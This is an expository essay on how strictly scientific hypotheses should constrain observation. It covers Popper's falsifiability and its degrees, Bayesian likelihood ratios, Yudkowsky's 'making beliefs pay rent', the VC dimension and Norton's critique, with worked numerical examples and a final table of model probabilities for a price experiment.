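# How strictly scientific hypotheses should constrain what we expect to observe

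## What it means for a hypothesis to constrain observation

A hypothesis constrains observation when it rules out things that somebody might well see. A forecast of "between 10 and 12 millimetres of rain tomorrow" does this, since it would be wrong on most days of the year and anyone with a rain gauge could catch the mistake. By contrast, "rain or no rain tomorrow" rules out nothing, because it is right whatever the weather. How much a scientific hypothesis should rule out is an old question in the philosophy of science, and philosophers, statisticians and scientists still disagree about it.

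In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper gave "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" as an example of a statement that is not empirical, because nothing could refute it. Laws of nature, by contrast, rule things out, and Popper wrote that "the more they prohibit the more they say". Much later, in *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar demand in terms of probability. He proposed that a theory should be called technical only if it sharply concentrates its probability on specific predictions made in advance. He called this "an extremely high standard of strictness" and, a few paragraphs later, with Darwin's theory in mind, "too strict". Much of the debate is about how far to relax that standard, and on what grounds.

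### Outcomes, likelihoods and odds

Suppose a weather station reports each day's rain as dry, under 10 mm, 10 to 12 mm, or over 12 mm. These four results form an *outcome space*, which is a full list of mutually exclusive results. A *hypothesis* is a claim about how the world is, such as that a slow storm front will cross the city overnight. A *prediction* is what the hypothesis implies about the outcome.

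A hypothesis hardly ever implies an observation on its own. To get from "a front will cross" to "the gauge will show rain", the forecaster also has to assume that the gauge works and that nobody has emptied it. Philosophers call these further premises *auxiliary assumptions*. They complicate refutation, because a dry gauge might mean that no front came or that leaves blocked the funnel. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists common explanations for an apparent clash between theory and observation, including a faulty instrument, contamination, an unsuitable statistical model and an error in data processing.

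Hypotheses about the weather seldom rule out any outcome completely. They make some outcomes probable and others improbable, and the probability that a hypothesis gives to an outcome is called its *likelihood*. In ordinary speech "likelihood" means the same as "probability", but here it always means the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, never the probability of the hypothesis. Yudkowsky compares probability to a lump of clay that a predictor has to distribute over the possible outcomes. The amount of clay is fixed, so putting more on "10 to 12 mm" leaves less for the other outcomes. The *strictness* of a hypothesis is how much of the range of possible outcomes it rules out or makes very improbable.

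The probability of the hypothesis itself comes in two versions: the *prior* probability, before a given observation, and the *posterior* probability, after it. Bayes' rule connects the two, and its most convenient form uses odds. In the version that the University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* gives for any two rival hypotheses A and B and any evidence E, it runs:

posterior odds of A to B = (probability of E given A ÷ probability of E given B) × prior odds of A to B

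The fraction in the middle is the *likelihood ratio*, also known as the Bayes factor. It is the whole contribution of the observation.

Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of a front, which is prior odds of 1 to 4. The table gives invented likelihoods, and its last column shows how likely she should think a front is after reading the gauge.

| Outcome | Likelihood if a front crosses | Likelihood if none does | Posterior probability of a front |
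|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 5% | 60% | 2% |
| Under 10 mm | 25% | 30% | 17% |
| 10 to 12 mm | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| Over 12 mm | 10% | 5% | 33% |

If the gauge shows 11 mm, the likelihood ratio is 60 to 5, or 12. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 12 gives 3 to 1, so the probability of the front rises to 75%. If the gauge is dry, the ratio is 5 to 60, the odds fall to 1 to 48, and the probability falls to about 2%. A light shower hardly changes her estimate, because it is about equally probable under both hypotheses.

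The same arithmetic shows that the success of the prediction "rain or no rain" provides no evidence about whether a front crosses. The prediction comes true with probability 100% whether or not one does, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4.

Counting the outcomes a hypothesis forbids is not enough to judge its strictness, because forbidding them helps only when competing hypotheses allow them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* states that an observation strongly supports a hypothesis only if it is highly probable under that hypothesis and improbable under its competitors. A forecast of "no rain tomorrow" in the Atacama desert forbids every reading on the rain gauge except zero. But the forecast is unlikely to be wrong, and a dry day would give it little support, since everybody else expects a dry day too.

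### Asking what a belief does not allow

A hypothesis can constrain what we expect to observe only if someone has worked out what it implies, and many arguments never get that far. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Making beliefs pay rent (in anticipated experiences)*, an essay for the website LessWrong, offered a test for noticing this. The test asks what we expect to see because of a belief and then, a harder question, what the belief rules out. If it rules out nothing, he calls it a "floating" belief, one that connects to other beliefs but not to any possible experience.

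His first illustration is the puzzle about a tree that falls in a forest where no one hears it. One person insists that it makes a sound, since the air vibrates. Another insists that it does not, since no brain processes any hearing. Both expect the same recording from a sound recorder left by the tree, and the same trace from electrodes attached to any brain in the world. They disagree about the word "sound", but not about anything either of them could observe. Another illustration is a student who learns that a novelist (invented for the example) is "retropositional", that retropositional authors show "alienated resublimation", and that alienated resublimation is the mark of retropositional authors. The student can pass a quiz on this but has no idea what he will find in the novels.

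The test allows beliefs about things nobody can see, as long as they help predict something observable. In Yudkowsky's example, someone drops a bowling ball from a tall building next to a clock. Nobody sees that gravity accelerates things at 9.8 metres per second squared, and hardly anyone can see that a building is about 120 metres tall, but together the two beliefs imply that the crash will come about five seconds after the drop. If the second hand was on the 12 when the ball left the roof, it should be on the 1 at the crash, not the 4. *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* closes by advising readers to ask what to anticipate before asking what to believe. Arbital's online tutorial *Bayesian view of scientific virtues* puts the same habit first in its list of virtues, saying that a good scientist should state what they do not expect to see if a theory is true.

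A hypothesis can constrain what we expect to observe without forbidding any outcome, so the question about what a belief does not allow is too demanding if taken literally. The hypothesis that a coin is fair allows all 1,048,576 possible sequences of twenty flips, including twenty heads. It is still a good hypothesis, because it makes eighteen or more heads very improbable, at about 1 chance in 5,000, while a heavy bias towards heads does not.

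It is better to ask which results would be improbable, but improbability alone is not enough, because any particular sequence of twenty coin flips has odds of about a million to one against it. Yudkowsky accepts that a theory may give a tiny probability to what happens, as long as no other theory gives it a higher one. A workable test is therefore to ask what you would expect to see less often if the belief were true than if some alternative were true.

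Another objection is that many respectable beliefs, such as "We should save more lives rather than fewer", forbid no observation. The advice to ask what your beliefs forbid doesn't forbid any either. The essay has a partial defence, since it advises people to look for a difference in anticipation when they are arguing over "a seemingly factual question", and moral advice doesn't concern such a question. But it also ends by declaring that every question of belief should flow from a question of anticipation, so readers can reasonably take it to cover all beliefs. Popper was more careful. He proposed falsifiability, the logical possibility of conflict with some observation statement, as a way to mark off empirical science, and he denied that it had anything to do with meaning. He wrote that it "draws a line inside meaningful language, not around it", and complained that many supposed refutations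 of his theory rested on confusing a criterion of empirical science with a criterion of meaning.

### Admissibility, preference and credence

That confusion has relatives. People who find that a hypothesis is hard to test often conclude that it is false, and people who find that it fits the data better than its rival often conclude that it is true. Neither step is valid. There are three separate questions to ask about a hypothesis:

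- *Admissibility*: may science consider it at all?
- *Preference*: is it better than some particular rival?
- *Credence*: how probable is it?

Popper (1957) drew a similar distinction in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*. He recalled that the problem that troubled him in 1919 was how to tell science from pseudo-science, not when a theory is true or acceptable. He took it for granted that science is often wrong and that a pseudo-science can be right by luck. His model of good science was Einstein's theory of gravitation, which had just passed a test during a solar eclipse. The result thrilled him and his fellow students, but he wrote that few of them would have said they believed the theory was true.

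Coin flips give a cleaner case because we can put numbers on them. Yudkowsky imagines ten flips that come out HHTTHTTTTH. Afterward, someone suggests that the coin is rigged to produce exactly that sequence.

The suggestion is admissible, and it is about as strict as a hypothesis can be, since it rules out 1,023 of the 1,024 possible results of the next ten flips. The evidence so far also favours it over the hypothesis that the coin is fair, with a likelihood ratio of about a thousand to one, because the observed sequence has a probability of 1 under this suggestion and 1 in 1,024 under a fair coin.

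The hypothesis that the coin was rigged to produce exactly this sequence is almost certainly false. Suppose you began by allowing a 1% chance that the coin was rigged somehow. That 1% has to be split among 1,024 ways of rigging it, one for each possible sequence, so this version started at about a thousandth of one percent. The flips favor it over a fair coin by a factor of about a thousand, which raises it to about 1%. You now know which way the coin is rigged, if it is rigged, but you have learned nothing about whether it is. If ten more flips produce the same sequence, the odds that the coin is rigged rise to about 10 to 1.

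The gap between preference and credence can also arise when nobody has made up a hypothesis after seeing the data. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a medical condition that affects 1 person in 15,000. Certain features of the eye appear in 70% of people who have the condition and 7% of those who don't. Seeing these features multiplies the odds of the condition by 10, which is respectable evidence, but the odds are still only about 1 in 1,500. By contrast, "rain or no rain" has a credence of 100% but does not constrain what we expect to observe.

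Preference is the hardest of the three to pin down, because "better" can mean more than one thing. When Popper writes "The more a theory forbids, the better it is", he ranks theories before any result is known. By that standard, a forecast of "between 10 and 12 mm" of rain tonight is better than a forecast of "some rain". A Bayesian who compares the two by their likelihoods has to wait for the gauge reading, and a reading of 3 mm would favor "some rain". Under either standard, beating one rival does not make a hypothesis probable, because a third that nobody has mentioned might beat them both.

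Some recent writers in effect reduce the question of whether a hypothesis is admissible to whether it is preferable to its competitors. Hart and Franks (2026), in *Rethinking the Scientific Method*, want to replace the falsifiability criterion with the question of whether a hypothesis makes predictions that discriminate between competitors. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) similarly treats refutation as a probabilistic judgement between competing models, whereas Popper saw it as a deduction from an observation.

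An advantage of this view is that it admits the fair-coin hypothesis without making an exception for it. But the verdict now depends on which competing hypotheses people have thought to list. Hart and Franks work with a finite set of hypotheses that scientists can revise, so a hypothesis might count as useful this year and useless the next only because its rivals have changed. It is debatable whether this is a defect or an accurate description of how science works.

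*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* instead attacks Popper on credence, stating bluntly that "Popper was wrong." It argues that evidence commonly raises or lowers rational confidence in a hypothesis without proving or refuting it, and that a specific, independently motivated theory deserves a higher prior than an arbitrary construction built to fit the existing data. This is a strong reply to Popper's refusal to assign probabilities to theories, since without priors the rigged-coin hypothesis always wins. But it doesn't address his original problem, because someone who assigns a probability to every theory can still ask whether anything could count against a given one.

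## Falsifiability and its degrees in Popper

In Vienna in 1919, Popper began to ask what could count against a theory. His friends there admired several ambitious new theories, including Einstein's theory of gravitation, Sigmund Freud's psychoanalysis and the "individual psychology" of Alfred Adler, who traced human behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper knew Adler and helped in the guidance clinics Adler had set up for children in working-class districts. He once described to Adler a case that did not seem to fit the theory. Adler explained it at once, though he had never seen the child, and when Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as part of that experience too.

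Popper suspected that Adler's first thousand cases were no better than the latest one, because Adler had interpreted each in the light of his theory and then counted it as confirmation. To show how little this proved, Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. A Freudian can attribute the first man's act to repression and the second's to sublimation. An Adlerian can say that both men needed to prove something to themselves, the first that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that either theory would fail to accommodate. He came to see this as a weakness of the theories, though their admirers considered it a great strength.

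Einstein's theory was different because it could easily have failed. It implied that the sun's gravity bends light, so stars close to the sun should look as if they had moved slightly away from it. The sun's glare normally hides these stars, but during an eclipse astronomers can photograph them and compare the picture with one of the same stars taken at night. The astronomer Arthur Eddington led an expedition that did this in 1919 and found the shift. A clear absence of a shift would have refuted the theory, and Popper was impressed that Einstein had risked the theory on a result that nobody before him would have expected.

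Popper admits in a footnote that this is slightly too simple. About half of the bending also follows from classical physics, if light consists of particles that gravity can pull on. Observers therefore had to distinguish three possible results: no shift, half of Einstein's shift, and all of it. Einstein's theory and this classical rival both predicted that starlight bends, so only the predicted size of the shift could separate them.

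The drowning example is weaker than it looks, because a theory can explain two opposite events and still forbid a great deal. The theory of gravity explains both why stones fall and why balloons rise, but a physicist who knows what a balloon contains can say beforehand that it will rise. So Popper's complaint must be that nothing an analyst could have learned about the two men would have told him which one would push the child in. He comes close to saying this in another footnote, where he asks what patients would have to do to refute psychoanalysis itself, rather than one analyst's diagnosis, and whether analysts had ever agreed on an answer. He still thought psychoanalysis had some value, and expected that much of it might one day belong to a testable psychology.

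### A relation between statements

Popper (1959) turned this contrast into a criterion in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the English edition of his 1934 book. The criterion relies on *basic statements*, his term for reports that some observable event happens at a particular place and time, such as "there is a white raven on this roof at noon today". The class of basic statements contains every self-consistent report of this kind, true or false, so many of its members contradict each other.

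Popper's chapter *Falsifiability* defines a theory as falsifiable if it divides all possible basic statements into two non-empty classes: those it contradicts, called its *potential falsifiers*, and those it permits. A report of a white raven on the roof is a potential falsifier of "All ravens are black", so that theory is falsifiable whether or not any white raven exists. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" has no potential falsifiers, so it is not falsifiable. A self-contradictory theory is not falsifiable either, because it contradicts every basic statement and permits none.

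Popper found that being able to derive predictions from a theory is not enough to make it empirical. From "every occurrence has a cause" and "a catastrophe is occurring here", anyone can deduce "this catastrophe has a cause". That is a prediction of sorts, but nobody could ever observe that a catastrophe had no cause.

A falsifiable theory need not be false, and even if it is, it may go unrefuted for centuries. Popper counts a theory as falsified only if scientists have accepted basic statements that contradict it and those statements report a reproducible effect, because a few stray reports may be mistakes. One birdwatcher's report of a white raven at dusk would not refute "all ravens are black", but a colony of white ravens that anyone could visit would.

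The criterion also does not cover whether people are trying to refute the theory. Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, an abridged reprint, remarks that logic may settle whether a statement is testable but not whether anyone makes an effort to test it. Someone can defend classical mechanics dogmatically even though it is scientific. A determined defender never has to give in, because he can always blame the experiment or an auxiliary assumption. Popper therefore added rules of method to his logical criterion. The supreme rule is that no other rule may protect any statement in science from falsification. People who call a stubborn opponent's claim "unfalsifiable" are often complaining that the opponent has broken this rule, even though the claim itself may be falsifiable.

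### Existential claims, missing deadlines and chance

One white raven would refute "all ravens are black", but nobody can verify the statement, because nobody can inspect every raven that ever lives. Finding one white raven would verify "there is a white raven", but no search could refute it. Laws of nature are refutable because they in effect deny that something exists. The law of conservation of energy, for instance, implies that there is no perpetual motion machine. Statements that only assert that something exists have no potential falsifiers, and Popper classes them as non-empirical, or "metaphysical".

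Many scientists find this absurd. In a blog post, *Why I am not a Popperian*, the physicist Bunn (2009) asks whether anyone really believes that "there is life on other planets" is unscientific while "there is no life on other planets" is scientific. He wonders whether he should insert "not" in his grant proposals to make them falsifiable. He admits that he has never read Popper and is criticizing the version of Popper's views that circulates among scientists.

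Popper answers that his verdict applies to existential claims in isolation, which scientists seldom investigate. For example, the claim that there is a chemical element with atomic number 72 cannot be falsified on its own. Searches for the element, now called hafnium, failed until the physicist Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory. Bohr's theory was falsifiable, and adding the existential claim to it ruled out more. An astronomer who wants money to look for life would likewise have to propose something more definite, for instance that microbes on a certain planet give off a certain gas in detectable amounts, which a good enough measurement could contradict.

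This describes research well, but the verdict on the bare claim is still odd, since a single discovery would conclusively establish that there is life on other planets. Popper himself says that universal and existential claims are logically symmetrical and that the asymmetry comes from his criterion, which he offers as a convention. Bunn prefers to ask whether a claim is "amenable to evidence", which he explains in two ways he considers equivalent. The first is that some possible result would be much more or much less probable if the claim were true than if it were false. The second is that we can imagine experiments that would bring the claim's probability arbitrarily close to one, and others that would bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

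The two tests give different results for his own example, the claim that there is life on other planets. Finding an organism on another planet would be far more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, so the claim passes the test about likelihoods. But searching even a million barren planets would not bring its probability close to zero, because life on a single unsearched planet would make it true. The test about likelihoods is better. Anyone who insists that evidence must be able to bring a claim's probability close to zero ends up close to Popper's verdict.

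Like existential claims, predictions without a deadline cannot be refuted. "This volcano will erupt again" could still come true however long the volcano stays quiet, whereas "this volcano will erupt before 2050" will be refuted if it hasn't erupted by then. Popper's example is a series of coin tosses. "Every head is immediately followed by a tail" is falsifiable, and false, but no run of tosses can contradict "every head is followed sooner or later by a tail", because the tail may still be to come. A deadline makes a prediction logically falsifiable, but not always usefully so, since nobody now alive will see a prediction fail if its deadline is the year 3000.

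Probability statements gave Popper more trouble because no finite set of data can contradict them. If a coin is fair, a thousand heads in a row is extremely improbable but possible, so it does not contradict the claim that the coin is fair. Repeated runs of this kind don't contradict it either, because together they make one longer improbable run, which is also possible. Popper admitted that probability statements cannot be contradicted in this way, and that their success in physics looked like "a fatal blow" to his ideas about method.

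Popper also thought that probability statements could do harm if their use was not restricted. Given enough time, particles that move at random will move in any pattern. Someone could therefore "explain" gravity by saying that all motion is random and that we happen to live in a period when things move as if they attracted each other, and could "explain" any other regularity in the same way.

Popper's solution was a rule that scientists should decide never to explain a reproducible regularity as an accumulation of accidents, and should treat extremely improbable results as if the hypothesis forbade them. He argued that with enough events, it hardly matters exactly how improbable a result must be to count as extremely improbable. The table shows why, using a fair coin and a box of gas in which each of 10²² molecules is equally likely to be in the left or the right half.

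| Combined probability of the results treated as forbidden | Heads permitted in 100 tosses | Permitted share of molecules in the left half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 40 to 60 | 50%, give or take 1 billionth of a percentage point |
| 1 in 1,000 | 34 to 66 | 50%, give or take 1.6 billionths |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 26 to 74 | 50%, give or take 2.4 billionths |

For the gas, all three cut-offs give predictions that no instrument could distinguish, so a physicist who repeatedly measured 51% of the molecules on the left could reject the hypothesis without choosing a cut-off. For the coin the choice matters, because thirty heads in a hundred tosses would refute fairness under a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 but not under one of 1 in 1,000,000. Popper designed his argument for cases like the gas. He had remarked that other cases could be reduced to this kind without much difficulty, but in a later note he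 doubted this and said that they need "very subtle statistical methods".

Popper accepts that improbable things happen, so the rule forbids only reproducible deviations. The molecules might all crowd into one corner for a moment, but a physicist who saw it could not make it happen again, and so could never rule out that he had made a mistake. Similarly, twenty heads in a row would not refute the fairness of a coin if it happened once, but it would if someone could produce it on demand. Every exact sequence of tosses is also improbable, but one of them has to occur, and this doesn't break the rule, which is broken only when a particular kind of deviation recurs predictably.

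On Popper's account, refuting a statistical hypothesis is not purely a matter of logic. A thousand heads in a row count against a fair coin only because scientists have agreed that they should. Popper accepted this openly, but it means his criterion covers statistical hypotheses only with the help of a convention.

### Comparing how much theories forbid

Falsifiability as defined so far is all or nothing, and almost any definite claim about the world is falsifiable. In the sixth chapter of his book, Popper makes it a matter of degree. He pictures all possible basic statements as a circle and a theory's potential falsifiers as a sector of it. The wider the sector, the more the theory risks being falsified and the more it tells us about the world. He calls the class of a theory's potential falsifiers its *empirical content*. He says theoretical science aims at theories whose sector covers nearly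 the whole circle, leaving only a small part for what actually happens.

Counting a theory's potential falsifiers does not show how falsifiable it is, because every falsifiable theory has infinitely many. If a report contradicts the theory, so does the same report with "and it is raining in Oslo" added. Popper points out that these infinite classes are all the same size by the usual mathematical measure, and he offers two other ways to compare them.

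The simpler one applies when everything that one theory forbids is also forbidden by another, which forbids something else besides. The other theory is then more falsifiable. Popper illustrates this with four possible laws about orbits:

| | The orbits are circles | The orbits are ellipses |
|---|---|---|
| All heavenly bodies with closed orbits | Forbids the most | Forbids less |
| Planets only | Forbids less | Forbids the least |

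A circle is a special kind of ellipse, and planets are only some of the heavenly bodies. So the law that all closed orbits are circles implies the other three laws, and any observation that refutes one of those three refutes it too. The weakest law, "all planetary orbits are ellipses", follows from each of the others. A theory can therefore forbid more by covering more things, which Popper calls *universality*, or by describing them more narrowly, which he calls *precision*.

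Comparing the observations that would refute each theory does not show whether "all planetary orbits are circles" or "all closed orbits are ellipses" is more falsifiable. A planet on an elongated ellipse would refute only the first, and a moon on an egg-shaped orbit would refute only the second. Popper calls such theories non-comparable by this method.

His other method, *dimension*, is meant to cover some of these cases. It compares hypotheses by how many observations are needed to refute them. Exactly one circle runs through any three points that don't lie on a straight line, so three such sightings of a planet are always compatible with a circular orbit, and refuting it takes a fourth. Popper gives the circle hypothesis a dimension of three. Fixing an ellipse takes five points, so the ellipse hypothesis has a dimension of five, and he says that at least six sightings are needed to refute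 it. A parabola has a dimension of four. Popper can therefore say that the circle hypothesis is easier to falsify than the parabola hypothesis, although neither implies the other. He also identifies the dimension with the number of free parameters, the numbers in the equation that the theorist may still adjust to fit the data.

Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009) point out in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* that these figures don't match Popper's own definition. By that definition, a theory has dimension *d* if no set of *d* observations can contradict it but some set of *d* + 1 can. Three sightings on a straight line would refute the ellipse hypothesis, because a straight line meets an ellipse in at most two points. Its dimension is therefore two, not five. The circle hypothesis also has dimension two, and allowing for small measurement errors raises both dimensions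 to three. Popper had confused the number of observations needed to pick out one curve from a family with the smallest number that could refute the whole family.

Corfield and colleagues compare Popper's dimension with a similar measure from machine learning theory, the *Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension. Suppose a computer has to tell women from men by plotting each person's height and weight as a point and drawing a straight line between the two groups. If three people's points form a triangle, some line will separate the women from the men, whichever of them are women. But four points, however they are arranged, can always be labelled so that no line separates the two groups. If they form a square, for example, this happens when women are at two opposite corners and men at the other two. The VC dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of points that can be arranged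 so that the rules can sort them correctly under every labelling, which for straight lines is three.

Popper's definition requires the rules to succeed for *every arrangement*. A straight line can't separate the man from both women when three people lie in a row in the order woman, man, woman, so Popper's dimension is two. If the computer also uses waist size and separates the groups with a flat surface, the VC dimension rises to four, but Popper's stays at two. Corfield and colleagues give the example of a woman of 60 kg and 160 cm with an 80 cm waist, a man of 70 kg and 170 cm with a 90 cm waist, and a woman of 80 kg and 180 cm with a 100 cm waist. The man lies exactly between the two women, so no flat surface can separate him from both.

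The VC dimension supports a guarantee that Popper's dimension does not. If a rule from a family with a finite VC dimension classifies a large random sample well, then with high probability it will classify further cases from the same population almost as well. The theory gives no such guarantee if the dimension is infinite, because such a family can fit any data. The number of free parameters is a poor guide to the VC dimension. One family of sine waves has only one adjustable parameter, yet it can match any labelling of any number of suitably placed points. Some other families have very many parameters and a low VC dimension. Popper thought of sine waves as simple curves, and he had not considered how many points it would take to refute the family.

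In Popper's defence, he may have had a different aim. Seldin and Schölkopf (2013), in *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension*, suggest that falsification is active, while most statistical learning is passive and uses whatever examples it is given. They find closer parallels to Popper in a branch of learning theory where the learner chooses examples and asks for their labels. A critic who can choose whom to measure will look for three people in a row, whom a random sample may never include. So Popper's definition, if not his arithmetic, suits someone who wants to know how soon a determined opponent could refute a theory.

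### From "forbids more" to "better"

Popper's one-line claim that a theory is better the more it forbids rests on reasons scattered through *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. Together they make an argument like this:

1. Everything a theory tells us about observable events consists of prohibitions.
2. So a theory that forbids more tells us more.
3. If it is false, there are also more observations that could expose it.
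4. Science aims at theories that are informative and easy to correct.
5. So, of two consistent theories that no observation has refuted, scientists should prefer the one that forbids more.

The first premise follows from Popper's definitions. It suits laws of nature well but leaves out bare existential claims, and it covers probability statements only through his rule. The second premise is hard to deny when one theory forbids everything the other forbids and more.

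The third premise is true in logic, but it may make no difference in practice. Extending a law about orbits from planets to all heavenly bodies adds potential falsifiers in galaxies where no telescope can make out an orbit. Popper recognized a version of this problem. He noted that no experiment can decide between two theories whose predictions differ by less than the instruments can detect, and his answer was that scientists should build better instruments.

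The fourth premise is a choice of goals. Popper says that value judgements guided his proposals, which he hopes will appeal to people who enjoy "the adventure of science". An engineer deciding whether a bridge will hold may have other priorities.

The conclusion needs both of its qualifications. Without the word "consistent", the best theory of all would be a self-contradiction, which forbids everything. Without the condition that no observation has refuted it, "all planetary orbits are circles" would still be better than "all planetary orbits are ellipses", although Johannes Kepler showed four centuries ago that it is false. Popper's one-line version leaves out both, so it works better as advice about which theory to test first. Kepler did start with circles, and Popper thinks this helped him because the circle hypothesis was precise enough for observations to contradict it. Popper calls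 that clear refutation Kepler's "first real success". But one astronomer's success is not much evidence that bold first guesses usually save time.

Often the argument can't rank two theories, because neither theory's potential falsifiers include the other's. Popper thought that any number for how much a theory forbids would be partly arbitrary, and he mentions the statements "all adult men are more than two feet high" and "all adult men are less than nine feet high". Whether the first forbids less than the second depends on how we measure height. If we count in feet, the first forbids a range of only two feet, while the second forbids every height from nine feet upwards. If we count in halvings and doublings, both ranges are endless, since we can go on halving two feet for ever.

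Scientists can usually choose between theories without ranking them by strictness. They only need to find a case that one theory forbids and the other permits. For example, a planet on a visibly elongated ellipse would refute "all planetary orbits are circles" but not "all closed orbits are ellipses".

A worse problem is that, by Popper's first method, adding an irrelevant claim can make a theory more falsifiable. "All planetary orbits are ellipses and all ravens are black" forbids everything that "all planetary orbits are ellipses" forbids, and white ravens as well. By Popper's argument, the longer theory is therefore better, although it adds nothing about planets.

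Popper's definitions block one version of this trick. Adding "and somewhere there is a ghost" leaves a theory's empirical content unchanged, because no observation could contradict the addition. But the definitions don't block the addition about ravens. Popper also says that the basic assumptions of a well-organised theory should include nothing superfluous, meaning nothing that isn't needed to derive the rest of the theory. But the assumption about ravens is needed to derive conclusions about ravens, so it is superfluous only if we have already decided that the theory is about planets.

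Popper remarks, more usefully, that scientists can often tell which part of a well-organised theory a failed prediction affects. A white raven would refute only the half about ravens, and no sighting of a planet would test that half. We therefore have two theories joined by the word "and", and we should judge them separately. This is sensible, but it means that a theory is not better just because it forbids more. The extra prohibitions should follow from the same assumptions as the theory's other predictions, as they do when someone replaces elliptical orbits with circular ones.

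### Is falsifiability too cheap?

Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, argues that good science differs from bad in how strongly the evidence supports it, not in whether it is falsifiable. Falsifiability is so easy to achieve that even hopeless theories have it.

Flat-earth theory is one of his examples. In the nineteenth century Samuel Rowbotham and Alex Gleason described the earth as a disc with the North Pole at its centre and a wall of ice around the rim. On such a disc the lines of longitude keep spreading apart south of the equator, so the southern tips of Africa and South America must be much farther apart than on a globe. A ship sailing between them could test this. Dowsing, the claimed ability to detect underground water with a stick, also makes testable predictions, and in 1986 a German government ministry paid for a test of 500 dowsers.

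Creationism is a more embarrassing example, because here scientists relied on the criterion. The US National Academy of Sciences declared in 1999 that creation science "cannot be meaningfully tested". Supporters of intelligent design replied by proposing a test, challenging biologists to describe a realistic Darwinian pathway to the rotating motor that bacteria use to swim. The Academy described one in 2008. Norton finds this response effective, but notes that by giving it the Academy conceded that the theory was falsifiable. He adds that even Freud may be a bad example for Popper, since the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued that Freud's theories are testable and have failed their tests.

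Norton also lists respectable ideas that are not falsifiable. Modern cosmology assumes that the universe is roughly uniform on a large enough scale. If space is infinite, no irregularity can refute this, because a defender can always say that the uniformity appears at a still larger scale. The theory of atoms was also unfalsifiable for most of its history, since atoms were supposed to be far too small to detect.

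A follower of Popper can answer much of this. Popper's question was separate from whether a theory is true or acceptable, so he could agree that flat-earth theory is both falsifiable and false. Norton objects that this gives it a status comparable to Newton's physics, which fitted the evidence of its time. But the two are comparable only in that observations can count against both, and they have fared very differently when tested. As for the respectable ideas, Popper did not use "metaphysical" as an insult, and he names early speculation about atoms as a metaphysical idea that helped science. The assumption about the universe resembles a prediction without a deadline, and it becomes falsifiable once cosmologists say how large the scale has to be.

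This answer creates a problem for Popper, though, because he set out to separate science from pseudo-science, and flat-earth theory is clearly pseudo-science. To exclude it, he has to turn to his rules of method and look at how people treat the theory. *Falsifiability* takes this view, holding that only the methods people apply to a system show whether they are treating it as an empirical theory. Dowsing is an example. When its conflict with known physics became hard to ignore, the physicist William Barrett proposed in 1911 that dowsers were clairvoyant. That seems a fair reason to call dowsing a pseudo-science, but the fault is in what its defenders did, and inspecting their predictions would not reveal it.

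Norton's case is strongest on the question of which theories to rely on. He cites the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who objected that Popper can say only that a theory has survived its tests so far, which gives no reason to expect it to survive the next one. Corfield and colleagues similarly complain that *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* does not explain how far we should trust astronomers' predictions of the next solar eclipse, which we all believe. A theory's degree of falsifiability can't settle this, because false theories can be as falsifiable as true ones.

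Still, Norton grants that unfalsifiability can be a useful warning sign. It may mean that no evidence bears on the claim, or that its defenders have been dodging evidence against it. He could have gone further, because a claim that no possible observation could make less probable is also one that no observation could support. If seeing something would make a claim more probable, then looking for it and not seeing it must make the claim less probable, even if only slightly.

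## How probability theory rewards precise predictions

Popper's case for theories that forbid more rested partly on a choice of goals, but probability theory supplies a reason that doesn't depend on that choice. The probabilities a hypothesis assigns to all possible outcomes must add up to 100%, so a hypothesis that permits more outcomes must give each one a lower probability on average. A result therefore favors a hypothesis that concentrated its probability on that result over one that spread its probability widely, even though both allowed it.

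### Four models of a price

Yudkowsky illustrates this with an experiment that yields a whole number from 0 to 99. It could be the last two digits of the price of a bag of walnuts, which someone checks every Wednesday. Four models predict the number:

- The *precise* model gives 90% to 51 and spreads the other 10% evenly, so each of the other 99 numbers gets 1 in 990.
- The *vague* model gives 90% to the fifties, which is 9% for each number from 50 to 59, and 1 in 900 to each number outside them.
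- The *ignorant* model gives 1% to every number.
- The *low-number* model gives 90% to the numbers from 0 to 9, and 1 in 900 to each of the others.

Suppose the price ends in 51. The precise model had given 51 a probability of 90%, while the vague model had spread 90% evenly over the ten numbers in the fifties. Both predictions came true, but the precise model gave 51 ten times as much probability. If the two models started out equally probable, and there are no others to consider, the precise model is now about 91% probable. To match it whichever number in the fifties came up, the vague model would have had to give each of them 90%, which is impossible because probabilities can't add up to more than 100%.

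The models need not start out equal, though. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the price wanders over the whole range, a 25% chance that it stays within some group of ten, and a 25% chance that it never changes. There are ten groups and a hundred possible fixed prices, so each group starts with 2.5% and each fixed price with 0.25%. That gives prior odds of 1:10:200:10 for the precise, vague, ignorant and low-number models. To update on a 51, we multiply each model's odds by the probability it gave to 51:

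1 × 0.9 : 10 × 0.09 : 200 × 0.01 : 10 × 1/900 = 0.9 : 0.9 : 2 : 0.011

Dividing each number by their sum turns the odds into probabilities. The table leaves out all the other groups and fixed prices. Yudkowsky rounds 1/990 and 1/900 to 0.1%, but these figures use the exact values.

| Model | Prior | After 51 | After 51, 51 | After 52, 51, 58 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 0.5% | 23.6% | 88.9% | 0.01% |
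| Vague | 4.5% | 23.6% | 8.9% | 97.3% |
| Ignorant | 90.5% | 52.5% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Low-number | 4.5% | 0.3% | 0.001% | 0.0002% |

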